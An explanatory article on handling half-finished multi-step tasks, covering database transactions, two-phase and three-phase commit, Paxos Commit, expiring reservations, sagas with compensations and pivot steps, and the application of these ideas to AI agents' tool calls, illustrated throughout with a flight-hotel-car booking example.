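# Sagas, compensating transactions and rollback: undoing the steps of a software task, and what cannot be undone

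## Tasks that fail halfway, and the terms needed to discuss them

Compensating transactions, sagas and rollback are methods for handling a software task that stops after only some of its steps are done. Database researchers developed most of the underlying ideas in the 1970s and 1980s for banks, airlines and other businesses that could not tolerate half-finished records. The same ideas apply wherever a task runs across systems that no single database controls, as an online purchase often does. Engineers have recently begun to apply them to AI agents.

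A program arranges a trip by booking a flight, a hotel room and a rental car, then charging the customer's card and emailing a confirmation. The airline and the hotel accept, but the rental company has no cars left. Which of these steps remain in effect depends on their order and on what the program does next.

| What happened | Flight | Hotel | Car | Charge | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops at the refusal | booked | booked | none | none | none |
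| The program had charged the card before it asked for the car | booked | booked | none | full price | none |
| The program ignores the refusal and carries on | booked | booked | none | full price | sent, and lists a car |
| The program cancels the hotel, then crashes | booked | cancelled | none | none | none |
| The rental company's reply never arrives | booked | booked | unknown | none | none |

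Nobody wanted any of these outcomes. If the program stops, it leaves a seat and a room off the market, which does little harm if someone notices soon, but if it carries on, the customer arrives at an airport where no car is waiting. A lost reply is a different problem because the program can't tell whether its request never arrived or the company took the booking and the answer was lost. It receives nothing in either case.

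*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) points out that some tasks would end early even on a perfect system, because of a typing error, insufficient funds, a cancellation or a timeout. Gray worked at Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. He used almost the same trip as an example to show the limits of the database methods of his day. Those methods are still the best place to start, because they completely solve the problem for the tasks they were designed to handle.

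### What a single database guarantees

Suppose the airline, hotel, rental company and bank all kept their records in one database. The program could then group its changes into a transaction. The *Transactions* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, describes a transaction as "a single, all-or-nothing operation". A transaction can either commit, at which point its changes become permanent and visible to others, or abort, in which case the database discards them. The program may abort the transaction if it finds bad input or no free cars. The database may also abort it, for instance when two transactions are each waiting for the other.

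The database guarantees this with a log, a running record of changes on storage that survives a crash. Each entry records the transaction, the object it changed, and the old and new values. For example, an entry might show that seat 14C was free and is now sold to this customer. To abort, the database goes back through the transaction's entries and restores the old values. To commit, it writes one more entry, the commit record, which makes all the changes permanent together. When the database restarts after a crash, it reads the log, repeats any committed changes that had not yet reached the main records, and undoes the changes of every transaction that lacks a commit record. A second crash during this repair does no harm, because the database checks whether each logged operation has already been done before applying it. In the trip example, the program finds no car and aborts, and the database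 frees the seat and the room.

A log alone would not be enough, because other transactions are running at the same time. Suppose one of them reads that seat 14C, the last on the flight, has been sold, so it closes the flight to further sales and commits. The trip program then aborts. The flight is now closed because of a sale that never took place, and the database can't abort the transaction that closed it, because that transaction has already committed. To prevent this, the database locks each record as a transaction changes it, and any other transaction that needs the record waits until the first has committed or aborted.

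Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, a survey from 1983, named four properties that a transaction must have, and their initials give the acronym ACID:

- *Atomicity*: all of the transaction's changes take place or none do, and the user can tell which.
- *Consistency*: a transaction that commits leaves the database in a legal state, for example with no seat sold twice.
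- *Isolation*: other transactions running at the same time cannot see what happens inside it.
- *Durability*: once a transaction has committed, its results survive any later malfunction.

Gray's paper listed the same properties except isolation, which it treated as a matter of how to build the system. Definitions of isolation still vary a little. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a design guide for programmers using its cloud services, requires transactions that run at the same time to give the same results as if they had run one after another. Both definitions would prevent the flight from being wrongly closed.

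Durability preserves wrong results as well as right ones. If a payroll program commits too small a payment, the database will not reverse it. Gray's remedy, which he called a compensating transaction, is a further transaction that pays the difference. Within one database, compensating transactions correct mistakes discovered later, but across several companies they are the usual way to undo anything.

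### Why three companies' systems do not

The real trip has no shared database. The airline handles the booking as a transaction in its own database, with its own log and locks, and commits when it confirms the seat. The hotel does the same with the room. Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles under this example" because the parties see the trip differently. The customer sees one transaction, the travel agent sees a series of steps, and each company sees only its own step, which for that company is a complete transaction.

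So when the rental company refuses, the program has nothing to abort and cannot make the airline's database restore the old value. It can ask the airline to cancel, but that is a new transaction on the airline's terms. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* notes that a cancelled flight may not be fully refunded.

The program also holds no locks. Once the airline commits the sale, others can see it and act on it, so restoring the exact old value can erase later changes. Suppose the flight had 40 free seats and the program booked one, leaving 39. Ten other people then book, leaving 29. Writing "40" back into the record would erase those ten sales, while the correct repair adds one seat, leaving 30. A single database can safely restore old values because its locks prevent anyone else from using the data in the meantime.

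The trip also has no commit record of its own. Each company knows when its part became final, but no single entry makes the whole trip final. If a program crashes between two bookings, there will be no log of the trip's progress unless the program kept one itself.

These difficulties concern effects, which are any changes that a step makes outside the program running it, such as a database row, a payment or a message. Looking up fares or calculating a sum in the program's own memory has no effect worth undoing. The email is an effect that even the single database could not have undone, because restoring database rows doesn't remove a message from somebody's inbox. At most, the database could have held the message until the transaction committed.

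Every method of recovery relies on idempotence. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. "Set booking 7731 to cancelled" is idempotent, but "refund 80 dollars" is not, because a bank that receives it twice will pay 160. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that sets technical standards for the internet, lists the web request types that replace or delete a named item as idempotent. It leaves out POST, the type that programs commonly use to create something new, such as an order. A program that does not know whether an idempotent request got through can send it again, as MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, explains. Microsoft's guide says the steps of an undo should be idempotent too, since the undo can also fail partway and somebody will have to run it again.

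### Going back and going forward

After the refusal, the program can recover in two ways. Backward recovery undoes the completed steps by cancelling the hotel and the flight, and the program tells the customer that there is no trip. Forward recovery completes the remaining step by asking the rental company again or finding a car somewhere else.

Whether the program should carry on or reverse its earlier steps depends mostly on why the step failed. AWS's *Saga patterns*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, separates faults in the underlying machinery from refusals by the application. If the rental company's server was down for a minute, the program should retry and carry on. If a payment is invalid, retrying will not help, and the program should reverse the earlier steps. The trip does not fit this division very well, though. "No cars left" is a refusal, and repeating the request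 is useless, but another rental company may have plenty. Microsoft discusses a similar case, in which a customer has booked three flights and then cannot get a room at the chosen hotel. It advises offering a different hotel before cancelling anything, and letting the customer decide, because the program cannot determine whether the trip is still worth taking.

The older engineering literature uses these words in other senses. *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance* (Pelliccione, Muccini and colleagues, 2010) uses "backward" for a return to an earlier state and "forward" for a move to any new correct state. By that standard, cancelling the flight for a fee is forward recovery, because the customer has lost the fee and so ends up in a new state. It reserves "compensation" for the use of spare capacity to mask an error while the service keeps running. For tasks made up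 of separate steps, the AWS usage is more helpful because it distinguishes between giving up the task and completing it, which is the choice somebody has to make when the car booking fails.

### When an AI agent runs the task

A programmer could have written the trip program described so far line by line. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses and issues the actions. Given the request "book me three days in Lisbon with a car", the model produces text that names an action and its details, perhaps a flight booking with dates and a passenger's name. This text is a tool call, which is a request to an outside program. That program may be anything from a file editor to an airline's booking service.

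The model only requests the call, and the agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out. The runtime reads the request, contacts the airline, and adds the airline's answer to the text that the model reads before choosing its next action. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or abandoned. Since tool calls pass through the runtime, it is a natural place to record them, and software there can also block or reverse a call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime extension that logs each call as pending before making it and marks it as completed or failed afterwards.

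Their motivating case is the same trip, in which the flight and hotel are booked but the car is refused. An agent differs from earlier software in when the order of its steps becomes known. In a conventional system, a programmer sets the order in advance and can also specify how to handle failures. For example, AWS publishes a model travel workflow that reserves the flight, reserves the car, takes the payment, confirms both reservations and sends a notice. It also specifies, before any customer uses it, that an error in taking the payment triggers a refund.

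An agent picks its steps while the task is running. Some agents look at each result before choosing the next action, and others draw up a whole plan and revise it when something goes wrong. Either way, nobody has written the recovery code in advance, and Perera and colleagues argue that nobody could, because a developer would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. The five steps of the trip can run in 120 different orders, and the agent may also take other steps, such as trying a second rental company or booking a train. The order affects recovery too, because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the agent chose the hotel to suit a late arrival, cancelling the flight may make the hotel booking unsuitable.

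The argument is strongest against recovery code written separately for each path. A runtime that has logged the tool calls could instead work backward through the log, whatever order the agent chose, provided that somebody has supplied a way to undo each call. This moves the difficulty from handling each path to undoing each tool's calls. It leaves open who should supply the undo operations and whether the model or the runtime should run them.

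Engineers have three main ways to handle a half-finished task. They can hold back every effect until all the participants have agreed to commit, as in two-phase commit. They can let each step take effect and compensate for it if a later one fails, as *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes. Or they can restore a saved state or an earlier version of the software. The hardest disagreement is about whether an agent's plan should be allowed to contain steps that cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the customer has since read.

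## Holding back every effect until all can succeed: two-phase commit

A single database can abort the trip because none of its changes are final until it writes the commit record. Two-phase commit extends this to several databases. A coordinator asks every participant whether it can commit, and tells them to make their changes permanent only if they all can. Until then, each participant keeps its changes provisional and its records locked, so no outsider can see or act on a booked flight without a hotel.

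The best argument for two-phase commit is that it makes compensation unnecessary. Nobody has to find out what the hotel charges for a cancellation, or write cancellation code that may itself fail. Two-phase commit also suits tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes an experimental IBM database in which a program could choose each operation based on earlier results, without declaring the whole transaction beforehand. A single abort undid the whole transaction, whatever path the program had taken. Perera and colleagues worry that no developer can write recovery code for every path an agent might take. That problem would not arise if all of the agent's tools supported two-phase commit.

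Lindsay recalls in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008) that Gray would have classed the confirmation email as a "real" action. The email still has to wait until after the commit. Some agent systems withhold irreversible tool calls in the same way.

### The protocol, step by step

Suppose the airline, the hotel, the rental company and the customer's bank have all agreed to take part, with the travel site's server as coordinator. Each has provisionally made its change and locked the record. In the version that Mohan and colleagues set out, a successful trip then goes as follows:

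1. The coordinator sends a prepare request to all four participants at once.
2. Each participant writes a prepare record to its log and waits until the record is on storage that survives a crash. Database engineers call this forcing the write. The participant then votes yes.
3. Once the coordinator has four yes votes, it forces a commit record to its own log. This one write makes the whole trip final, and the program can now tell the customer.
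4. The coordinator sends a commit message to each participant.
5. Each participant forces a commit record, sends an acknowledgement, makes its changes permanent and releases its locks.
6. After the fourth acknowledgement, the coordinator writes an end record and discards its information about the trip.

Each write has to reach storage before the message that depends on it is sent. If the hotel voted yes and then crashed before its prepare record reached storage, it would restart with no trace of the vote and abort, while the coordinator might already have told the others to commit. The coordinator can safely forget the trip once it has the acknowledgements, because a participant sends one only after forcing the outcome to its own log and so will never need to ask again.

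With *n* participants, this takes 4*n* messages and 2*n* + 1 forced writes, or 16 messages and nine forced writes for the trip. The coordinator also writes an end record, which it need not force. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) count 3*n* − 1 messages, or 11, because they leave out the acknowledgements and let one participant start the protocol by sending its yes vote without waiting for a prepare request. The elapsed time grows more slowly than the number of messages, because messages to different participants travel in parallel. In their version, every participant learns the outcome after four message delays, regardless of *n*.

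Mohan and colleagues also found ways to reduce the work in common cases. A participant that only looked something up, such as a fare, can report this instead of voting yes. It then releases its locks, writes nothing to its log and takes no part in the second phase.

Now suppose the rental company has no cars. It forces an abort record to its log, votes no and releases its locks immediately, because one no vote is enough to abort the trip. The coordinator sends abort messages to the other three, which restore the old values from their logs. The seat and the room become available again, and the bank has moved no money, so nobody owes a refund. The coordinator also aborts if the rental company's server has failed and sends no vote.

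### When the coordinator crashes

Before it votes, a participant can abort on its own for any reason. After voting yes, it can no longer do so, and it is *in doubt* until it receives the decision. Suppose the hotel votes yes and then receives nothing more because the coordinator has crashed. The correct outcome depends on when the crash happened.

| When the coordinator crashed | Decision in its log | What the hotel has received | Correct outcome |
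|---|---|---|---|
| Before it forced the commit record | none | nothing since its vote | abort |
| Just after it forced the commit record | commit | nothing since its vote | commit |
| After it sent the commit message to the airline only | commit | nothing since its vote | commit, and the airline has already done so |

The hotel cannot tell which of these cases is true, so it has to wait. Aborting in the third case would leave the customer with a flight and no room, and committing in the first would sell a room to somebody with no flight.

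It also has to keep the room locked while it waits, so that it can carry out either decision. Without the lock, another guest could take the room, and the hotel could not honour its yes vote. Restarting the hotel's system does not release the lock, because the database restores it from the prepare record. The wait ends when the coordinator restarts and reads its log. If it finds a commit record, it sends the commit messages again. If it finds no record of the trip, it answers any inquiry with an abort.

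The participants could try asking each other. If the airline has received the commit message, the hotel can safely commit too. If the rental company has not yet voted, it can abort, and the others can abort too. But if all the participants that can be reached have voted yes but received no decision, they must wait. Mohan and colleagues designed an extension that allowed participants to ask each other, but did not build it because it added a phase to the protocol and more messages or forced writes to ordinary transactions. They argued that in a well-managed system, a coordinator would rarely fail in the short interval between the votes and the decision.

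For the rare cases, they gave operators a command that lists in-doubt transactions and forces them to commit or abort. If only the network link had failed, the operator could telephone the coordinator's site and ask what it had decided. A wrong guess would leave the task half finished, which the protocol is meant to prevent. This safeguard is reasonable inside one company, where the operator knows whom to call, but much less so for a hotel waiting on the server of a travel site it has never dealt with.

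### What three-phase commit adds

Dale Skeen proposed three-phase commit in the early 1980s to remove this wait. The protocol adds a step between the vote and the commit. After collecting the yes votes, the coordinator tells every participant that the vote was unanimous, in a message usually called a pre-commit. It sends the commit messages only after all participants have acknowledged the pre-commit, so none can commit while another is still unsure how the vote went.

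If the coordinator crashes, the surviving participants can check whether any of them has received the pre-commit message. If any has, they all commit. If none has, no participant can have committed, including any that has crashed, so they all abort. The drawback is that every transaction needs a third round trip, even when nothing fails.

This reasoning works only if participants can tell a crashed participant from an unreachable one. Suppose the coordinator crashes after sending the pre-commit message only to the airline, and the network splits at the same moment. The airline can now reach only the bank, and the hotel can reach only the rental company. The airline and the bank find a pre-commit message and commit. The hotel and the rental company find none, assume that the others have crashed, and abort. The customer has paid for a flight but has no room or car. A long delay can cause the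 same failure, because a participant that hears nothing within its time limit may wrongly assume that the others have crashed.

No protocol can remove this difficulty entirely. *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery* (Mohan, Strong and Finkelstein, 1983) cites Skeen's observation that no non-blocking protocol can tolerate enough lost messages to partition the network. *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983) finds fundamental limits in every case it examines, including partitions in which no messages are lost.

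A protocol can still reduce the situations in which participants must wait. Gray and Lamport complained that earlier attempts to replace a failed coordinator lacked a complete algorithm with a proof. A standard textbook, for example, did not explain what a participant should do if two processes both claimed to be the current coordinator. Their own protocol, Paxos Commit, records each participant's vote on a group of machines using Paxos, an established method for agreeing on a value even if some machines fail. With 2*F* + 1 machines, the protocol can make progress even if any *F* of them fail. Ordinary two-phase commit is the special case in which *F* is zero.

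Tolerating one failure therefore takes three machines. When processes share machines where possible, Gray and Lamport count 17 messages for a transaction with five participants, compared with 12 for two-phase commit. Requiring a majority also prevents the two halves of a split network from reaching opposite decisions. A participant cut off from the majority still has to wait, but a single failed coordinator no longer blocks the other participants.

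### Whether the method works at large scale

Even without a crash at the worst moment, a transaction can commit only if all its participants are working at the same time. If five participants each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are working 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. Each is down for just under nine hours a year, but there are about 44 hours a year when at least one is down. With 100 such participants, all are working only about 90.5% of the time.

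Pat Helland, who began working on transactions at Tandem in 1982, used this kind of reasoning to make the best-known case against two-phase commit. In *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007), he compared systems that offer transactions across many machines to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. In the 2017 version, he compares them to an aeroplane that needs all its engines to fly, so each added engine makes it less reliable. He writes that in most such systems the failure of a single machine stalls commits. In the protocol described above, strictly speaking, only the failure of the coordinator's machine does this. A participant that fails after voting yes does not stop the others from learning the decision. One that fails before voting causes an abort, so a customer's attempt to book a trip still fails.

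Helland also has an argument that does not depend on failures. He imagines a business growing until its records occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. One order will still fit on one machine, but the programmer cannot know which other records share that machine, because the system moves records as it grows. A program that updates two records on the same machine in one local transaction may pass every test, then break when one of them moves. Helland concludes that programmers should confine each transaction to a single "entity", a set of data with its own unique key, and connect entities by messages. Since messages can arrive twice or in the wrong order, each entity must also keep track of which messages it has processed.

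This puts a good deal of work on the application programmer, and Google's engineers thought it was the wrong trade-off. In *Spanner*, the paper on Google's worldwide database, Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2013) cite Helland's 2007 paper among those claiming that two-phase commit causes too many performance or availability problems. They would rather have programmers deal with slow transactions as bottlenecks appear than always code around the lack of transactions.

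Spanner reduces the availability problem by making each participant a group of copies, typically spread over three to five data centres. The copies record votes and decisions in a shared log, which they maintain using Paxos, and a record counts once a majority has it. If the machine leading a group fails, another can take over and restore the locks of any transaction still in doubt. It may first have to wait for the old leader's lease (ten seconds by default) to expire. A coordinator's crash therefore usually causes a short delay instead of an indefinite one.

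Replication can cut the yearly downtime calculated earlier from 44 hours to about eight minutes. Suppose each of the five participants consists of three copies, any two of which are enough, and each copy works 99.9% of the time. All five participants are then available about 99.9985% of the time. Real downtime would be longer, because copies running the same software can all fail from the same bug.

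Corbett and colleagues also measured how commit time grew with the number of participants. The mean was 14.6 milliseconds for one participant, 23.9 for five, 33.8 for 50 and 122.5 for 200. These results weaken the claim that the protocol is too slow for more than a handful of machines, but the data centres in the test were less than a millisecond apart, so a transaction spanning continents would take longer.

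Helland acknowledges Spanner in his 2017 version, but objects that most application developers have no access to such systems. That objection has weakened because Google began selling Spanner as a cloud service in 2017. His other objection, that many applications cross what he calls trust boundaries, is harder to answer. Replicating the coordinator will not persuade an airline to let another company's coordinator control its seats.

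### Why companies rarely offer a prepare call

In 1991 X/Open, a consortium of computer companies, published XA, a standard set of calls between a coordinator and the databases or message queues taking part in a transaction. The coordinator uses these calls to prepare, commit or roll back each participant's part of the transaction, and to list the transactions left in doubt after a crash. WS-AtomicTransaction, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2007, defines similar exchanges as web-service messages, so that software from different vendors can take part over a network.

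An airline could therefore offer travel sites a prepare call, but it would have good reasons not to. After voting yes, it could not sell the seat to anyone else until the travel site's coordinator announced a decision. If that coordinator went offline on Friday evening, the seat might still be locked when the flight left on Saturday. A careless customer could lock dozens of seats this way, and a hostile competitor could prepare every seat on the plane and never send a decision. The airline's staff could force an abort, but then its yes vote would no longer guarantee that it could commit the booking.

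A companion web-service standard, WS-BusinessActivity, covers long-running tasks between organisations and relies on compensation instead. Two-phase commit is most useful where one organisation controls all the participants and each transaction is short. An online shop can use it to update its order and stock databases together, but the shop cannot expect the same promise from a courier.

### Reservations that expire

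Companies do often make a weaker promise to strangers. An airline may hold a seat until midnight without payment. A bank may authorise a card payment, which sets the money aside so that a merchant can collect it later. Programmers call a protocol built from such promises *try-confirm-cancel*. The program tries to reserve everything it needs. If every reservation succeeds, it confirms them all. Otherwise, it cancels the ones it has.

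Helland recommends this approach, which he calls tentative operations, for reaching agreement without distributed transactions. In his example, a warehouse sets stock aside for an order without knowing whether the order will go ahead. Where a database would use a lock, the warehouse keeps an ordinary business record, such as "reserved for order 512". Other customers can still buy the remaining stock, and staff can see why some of it is unavailable. He compares a larger agreement to a house sale, in which the buyer, the seller and the lender each deal with an escrow company, a neutral party that decides when the sale closes. The escrow company acts as the coordinator, and the others accept its decision because they agreed to beforehand.

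A reservation works much like a yes vote. The airline has checked that the seat exists and promised not to sell it to anyone else, and the customer can still decline it. If the rental company has no cars, the program cancels the seat and room reservations and releases the card authorisation before the merchant has collected any money. If the program crashes before confirming anything, the reservations expire and the companies can sell the seat and the room again without an operator having to intervene. An airline can therefore offer a hold to a travel site that it would not trust as a coordinator.

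The expiry also removes the guarantee that all participants will reach the same outcome. Suppose the seat reservation lasts 24 hours and the room reservation lasts two. The program confirms the seat, then crashes and stays down for three hours. By the time it restarts, the hotel may have sold the room to someone else. Under two-phase commit, the hotel would still be holding the room, unable to sell it. The expiry limits the hotel's losses but leaves the customer at risk of having a seat but no room.

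A programmer can make this outcome less likely. The program can record each confirmation in a durable log, so that after a crash it can look up which reservations it still has to confirm. It can ask for reservations that last much longer than its usual outages, although companies may charge for these because they can't sell the reserved stock to anyone else. It can also confirm reservations in the order they expire. In this example, it would have confirmed the room before crashing, and the seat would still have been on hold three hours later. None of these measures helps if the outage outlasts every remaining reservation, or if a company refuses a confirmation it had promised to accept. By then the program can no longer abort the booking it has confirmed, so it has to cancel that booking on the terms of the company that sold it or find another way to complete the trip.

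## Letting each step take effect and compensating later: sagas

A saga includes such cancellations in the plan from the start. It is a sequence of separately committed transactions, each paired with a compensation, which is a new action that counteracts the committed step without necessarily restoring the earlier state. The trip program books the flight and then the hotel, and each company commits its sale at once. If the rental company has no cars, the program cancels the room and then the seat. Unlike under two-phase commit, no company has to keep anything locked while it waits for another's decision. But other people can see and act on bookings that the program later cancels.

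### Splitting up long transactions

Garcia-Molina and Salem were mainly concerned with long transactions on ordinary databases, such as producing a bank's monthly statements or processing insurance claims. These could run for hours or days, and their locks kept shorter transactions waiting for the same records. Long transactions also deadlock more often. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked, until the database aborts one. The paper cites an analysis by Gray in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling that number would make deadlocks 16 times as frequent. A long transaction is also more likely to be running when the system crashes, and aborting it throws away more work.

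The paper "Sagas" proposes splitting a long task into a series of smaller transactions. Suppose a program books seats on five flights and pauses after each one for the customer's next choice. It can release each flight's records as soon as it has the seat, so other customers wait only for the booking in progress. But a crash could leave the customer with three seats out of five, so the system has to keep track of the series and either finish it or undo it.

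If a saga consists of transactions T1 to Tn, the programmer supplies compensations C1 to Cn−1. The system then guarantees to run either the whole sequence,

T1, T2, …, Tn

or the first j transactions followed by their compensations in reverse order,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

for some j from 0 to n − 1. If the trip has five steps and the third, the car, fails, then j is 2. The program books the flight, books the hotel, cancels the hotel and cancels the flight. If the first step fails, j is 0 and there is nothing to undo. The last transaction needs no compensation because the saga is complete once it commits.

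This guarantee specifies which transactions will run, but not what state the database will be in afterwards. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a compensation that cancels a seat reservation has to subtract one from the current number of bookings, because restoring the old number would erase any bookings made since.

### Recovering from a crash

In their design, the database logs sagas as well as transactions. It records the start and end of each saga and, as each transaction ends, the name of its compensation and any details the compensation will need, such as a booking number. After a crash, the database first cleans up half-finished transactions in the usual way. It then finds sagas with a start record but no end record and runs the compensations for their committed transactions, latest first. The compensations are logged transactions too, so after a second crash the log shows which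 ones remain. If a database lacks this feature, a separate program that is always running can keep the same records in ordinary tables and do the same job.

The system can abort an ordinary transaction using the old values in the log, but a compensation needs application code. If a crash destroys that code, the system cannot undo the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested keeping backup copies, as operators already did for the database software. They also suggested storing the code in the database, where the first transaction of each saga could enter all the code the saga might need later.

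A saga can fail to undo its steps if the program containing its compensation code crashes. *AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a trip-booking saga written, with its compensation code, as a single cloud function, a short-lived program that a cloud provider starts on request. The function cancelled earlier bookings when a simulated company refused a request, but cancelled nothing when the researchers terminated it in the middle of a call, because the compensation code and the list of completed steps were lost with it. The researchers' own system logs each call outside the function before forwarding it, and runs the compensations from there. In their tests, it left behind no effects that compensation could have undone. All the companies were simulated, so the tests did not cover a real airline refusing a cancellation.

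It would be wasteful to undo a whole saga because of a crash near the end. The programmer can therefore set save-points between transactions, at which the system saves the state of the running program. After a failure, the system compensates only for the transactions since the last save-point and then continues from there. Garcia-Molina and Salem give this example:

T1, T2, C2, T2, T3, T4, T5, C5, C4, T4, T5, T6

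The program set a save-point after T1, and the system crashed after T2 had committed. It ran C2 to return to the save-point and then ran T2 again. The next failure came after T5. There must have been another save-point after T3, because the system ran only C5 and C4 before resuming with T4.

Such a sequence is not always acceptable. If T2 books a hotel room, the customer might have to pay a cancellation fee after C2, or someone else might take the room before T2 runs again. In that case, the paper recommends either using no save-points or setting one at every transaction, so that the system never has to undo a committed step to resume.

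If a saga has a save-point at every transaction and no command for abandoning it, the system needs no compensations. After a crash, the system aborts the transaction in progress and starts it again. This is pure forward recovery, and it works only if every transaction will succeed after enough attempts. A bank that adds interest to each of its accounts can usually meet this condition, but the trip program can't, because the rental company may have no cars however many times the program tries to book one.

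### What other people can see in the meantime

Each transaction in a saga is isolated while it runs, but other transactions can use its results before the saga finishes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes a shop whose customer buys something and later returns it. In the meantime, the shop may have ordered more stock from its supplier and added the customer to its mailing list. The shop then has to decide whether to cancel the supplier's order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to give a refund or store credit. These decisions depend on business policy and can't be worked out from the database log.

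Microsoft lists three kinds of error that can occur when sagas overlap:

- *Lost update*: one saga overwrites another's change, as when a compensation writes back an old count of bookings.
- *Dirty read*: a program acts on a change that another saga has made but may still withdraw.
- *Fuzzy read*: two steps of the same saga find different values because somebody changed the data between them. For example, a fare might be 300 dollars when the program checks the customer's budget and 340 when it pays.

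An ordinary database can prevent these errors automatically, but the programmer of a saga has to choose protections and build them in. Chris Richardson counts this among the method's main drawbacks in *Pattern: Saga*. Microsoft describes six countermeasures, which could apply to the trip as follows.

| Countermeasure | What the trip's programs would do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic lock | mark the seat "pending" until the trip is settled, so that other programs can wait or choose another seat | a stalled saga can leave the mark in place |
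| Commutative updates | add and subtract bookings instead of writing totals, so that the order does not matter | suits counts and balances, but not a choice of seat |
| Pessimistic view | award loyalty points only when the trip can no longer be cancelled | the customer waits longer for the points |
| Reread values | check the fare again just before paying, and start again if it has changed | the fare may keep changing |
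| Version file | record every operation on a booking, so that a cancellation that arrives before its booking can wait for it | the records take up space and add work |
| Risk-based choice | use a saga for cheap trips and two-phase commit for expensive ones | needs companies that support both |

A semantic lock brings back some of the waiting that sagas were meant to remove, but it is less restrictive than a database lock because other programs can still read the record and handle the mark in their own way.

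Changing what the database stores can help too. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a task that withdraws money from one account, does some other work, and then pays the money into another account. If the program keeps the amount only in its own memory, an audit that runs in the meantime will find money missing. The program can instead record the amount in the database as funds in transit, so that the audit can include it. Whoever writes the audit has to know about this record, so Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend planning for it when designing the database.

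### When a compensation leaves no trace

Korth and colleagues defined a condition under which the database shows no sign that a cancelled step ever ran. They call the step T and its compensation CT. T's dependents are the transactions that read data T had changed. Suppose T, its dependents and CT all run from some starting state. The result is *sound* if the dependents, running alone from the same starting state, could have produced the same final state.

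The result is sound if every operation of the dependents commutes with every operation of CT, meaning that the two have the same effect in either order. One can then imagine moving CT's operations back past those of the dependents until they come immediately after T. There, CT cancels T, and only the work of the dependents remains.

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 60 bookings. Transaction T books five seats, which makes 65. Another customer books three, which makes 68, and the compensating transaction CT then cancels the five, leaving 63. The total would also be 63 if T had never run, or if CT had cancelled the five seats before the other customer booked.

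The example in the paper starts with 95 bookings and also keeps a count of rejected requests.

| Event | Seats booked | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 95 | 10 |
| T books five seats | 100 | 10 |
| The airline rejects another customer's request for three | 100 | 11 |
| CT cancels the five seats | 95 | 11 |
| *Result if only the other customer had asked* | *98* | *10* |

Here the order does matter, because the airline would have accepted the request if the cancellation had come first. The compensation removes T's five bookings but not the rejection that T caused, so the airline has lost a sale of three seats. Additions and subtractions commute with each other, but a test such as "are there three seats left?" may not commute with them. Compensation therefore works best when there is plenty of stock and is most likely to harm other customers when stock is scarce.

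Korth and colleagues regard this outcome as acceptable even though it is not sound. They define weaker standards, under which the final state only has to resemble the state that would have resulted without T in some stated respect. For the flight, the requirement might be that the airline has sold no more than 100 seats. Most businesses could accept that, though it doesn't help the customer who was turned away. A compensation can also do more than reverse a step. In the paper's example, a cancellation also moves people from a waiting list to the confirmed list.

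If a business needs soundness, the paper recommends letting only certain transactions read results that a compensation might still undo. The others have to wait, as they would under ordinary locking. On a nearly full flight, any request that depends on how many seats are left would have to wait.

### Choosing the point of no return

A saga does not need a compensation for every step if the programmer puts the steps in the right order. The compensable steps, which the program can undo, come first. Then comes the pivot step, after which the program can only go forward. Retriable steps, which the program can repeat until they succeed, come last. The trip could follow this order:

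| Step | Kind | What the program does if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Book the car | compensable | stops, with nothing to undo |
| Book the hotel | compensable | cancels the car |
| Book a refundable flight | compensable | cancels the hotel and the car |
| Charge the card | pivot | cancels the flight, the hotel and the car |
| Send the confirmation email | retriable | sends it again |

The car comes first because the rental company is the most likely to refuse. If it turned down one request in ten, booking the car last would mean cancelling the flight and the hotel on one trip in ten, while booking it first would leave nothing to cancel. Failed sagas also use computing resources, and *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) puts the extra messages and processing at up to double.

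The program could refund the card, so the charge does not have to be the pivot. It is a convenient choice because once the bank has accepted the charge, no company can refuse any of the remaining steps. The email goes last because the program can't take it back. arc42's *saga pattern*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, lists an irreversible action before the pivot as a design error and recommends making such an action either the pivot or a retriable step.

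A non-refundable flight requires a different order. Booking it is not retriable, because the airline can refuse, and not compensable, because the customer can't get the money back, so it has to be the pivot. The program books the car and the hotel and gets a card authorisation before booking the flight, then collects the payment and sends the email.

If the hotel is non-refundable too, no order is safe, because the second booking could fail after the first is final. A saga can safely include only one step that a company can refuse and the program cannot undo. The program could ask the hotel to hold a room temporarily, since confirming a held room is much less likely to fail than booking a new one. The customer could also pay more for a refundable rate.

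### A coordinator or a chain of events

Companies often build large applications from microservices, small programs that each have their own database. A saga that runs across several of them needs a way to start the next step and the compensations. Richardson compares two designs using an online shop that gives its customers credit. In both, the order service first creates an order and marks it "pending". In *choreography*, the order service then publishes a message, called an event, about the new order. In response, the customer service tries to reserve credit and publishes the result, and the order service approves or rejects the order. In *orchestration*, a coordinator sends the customer service a request to reserve credit, waits for the reply, and then approves or rejects the order.

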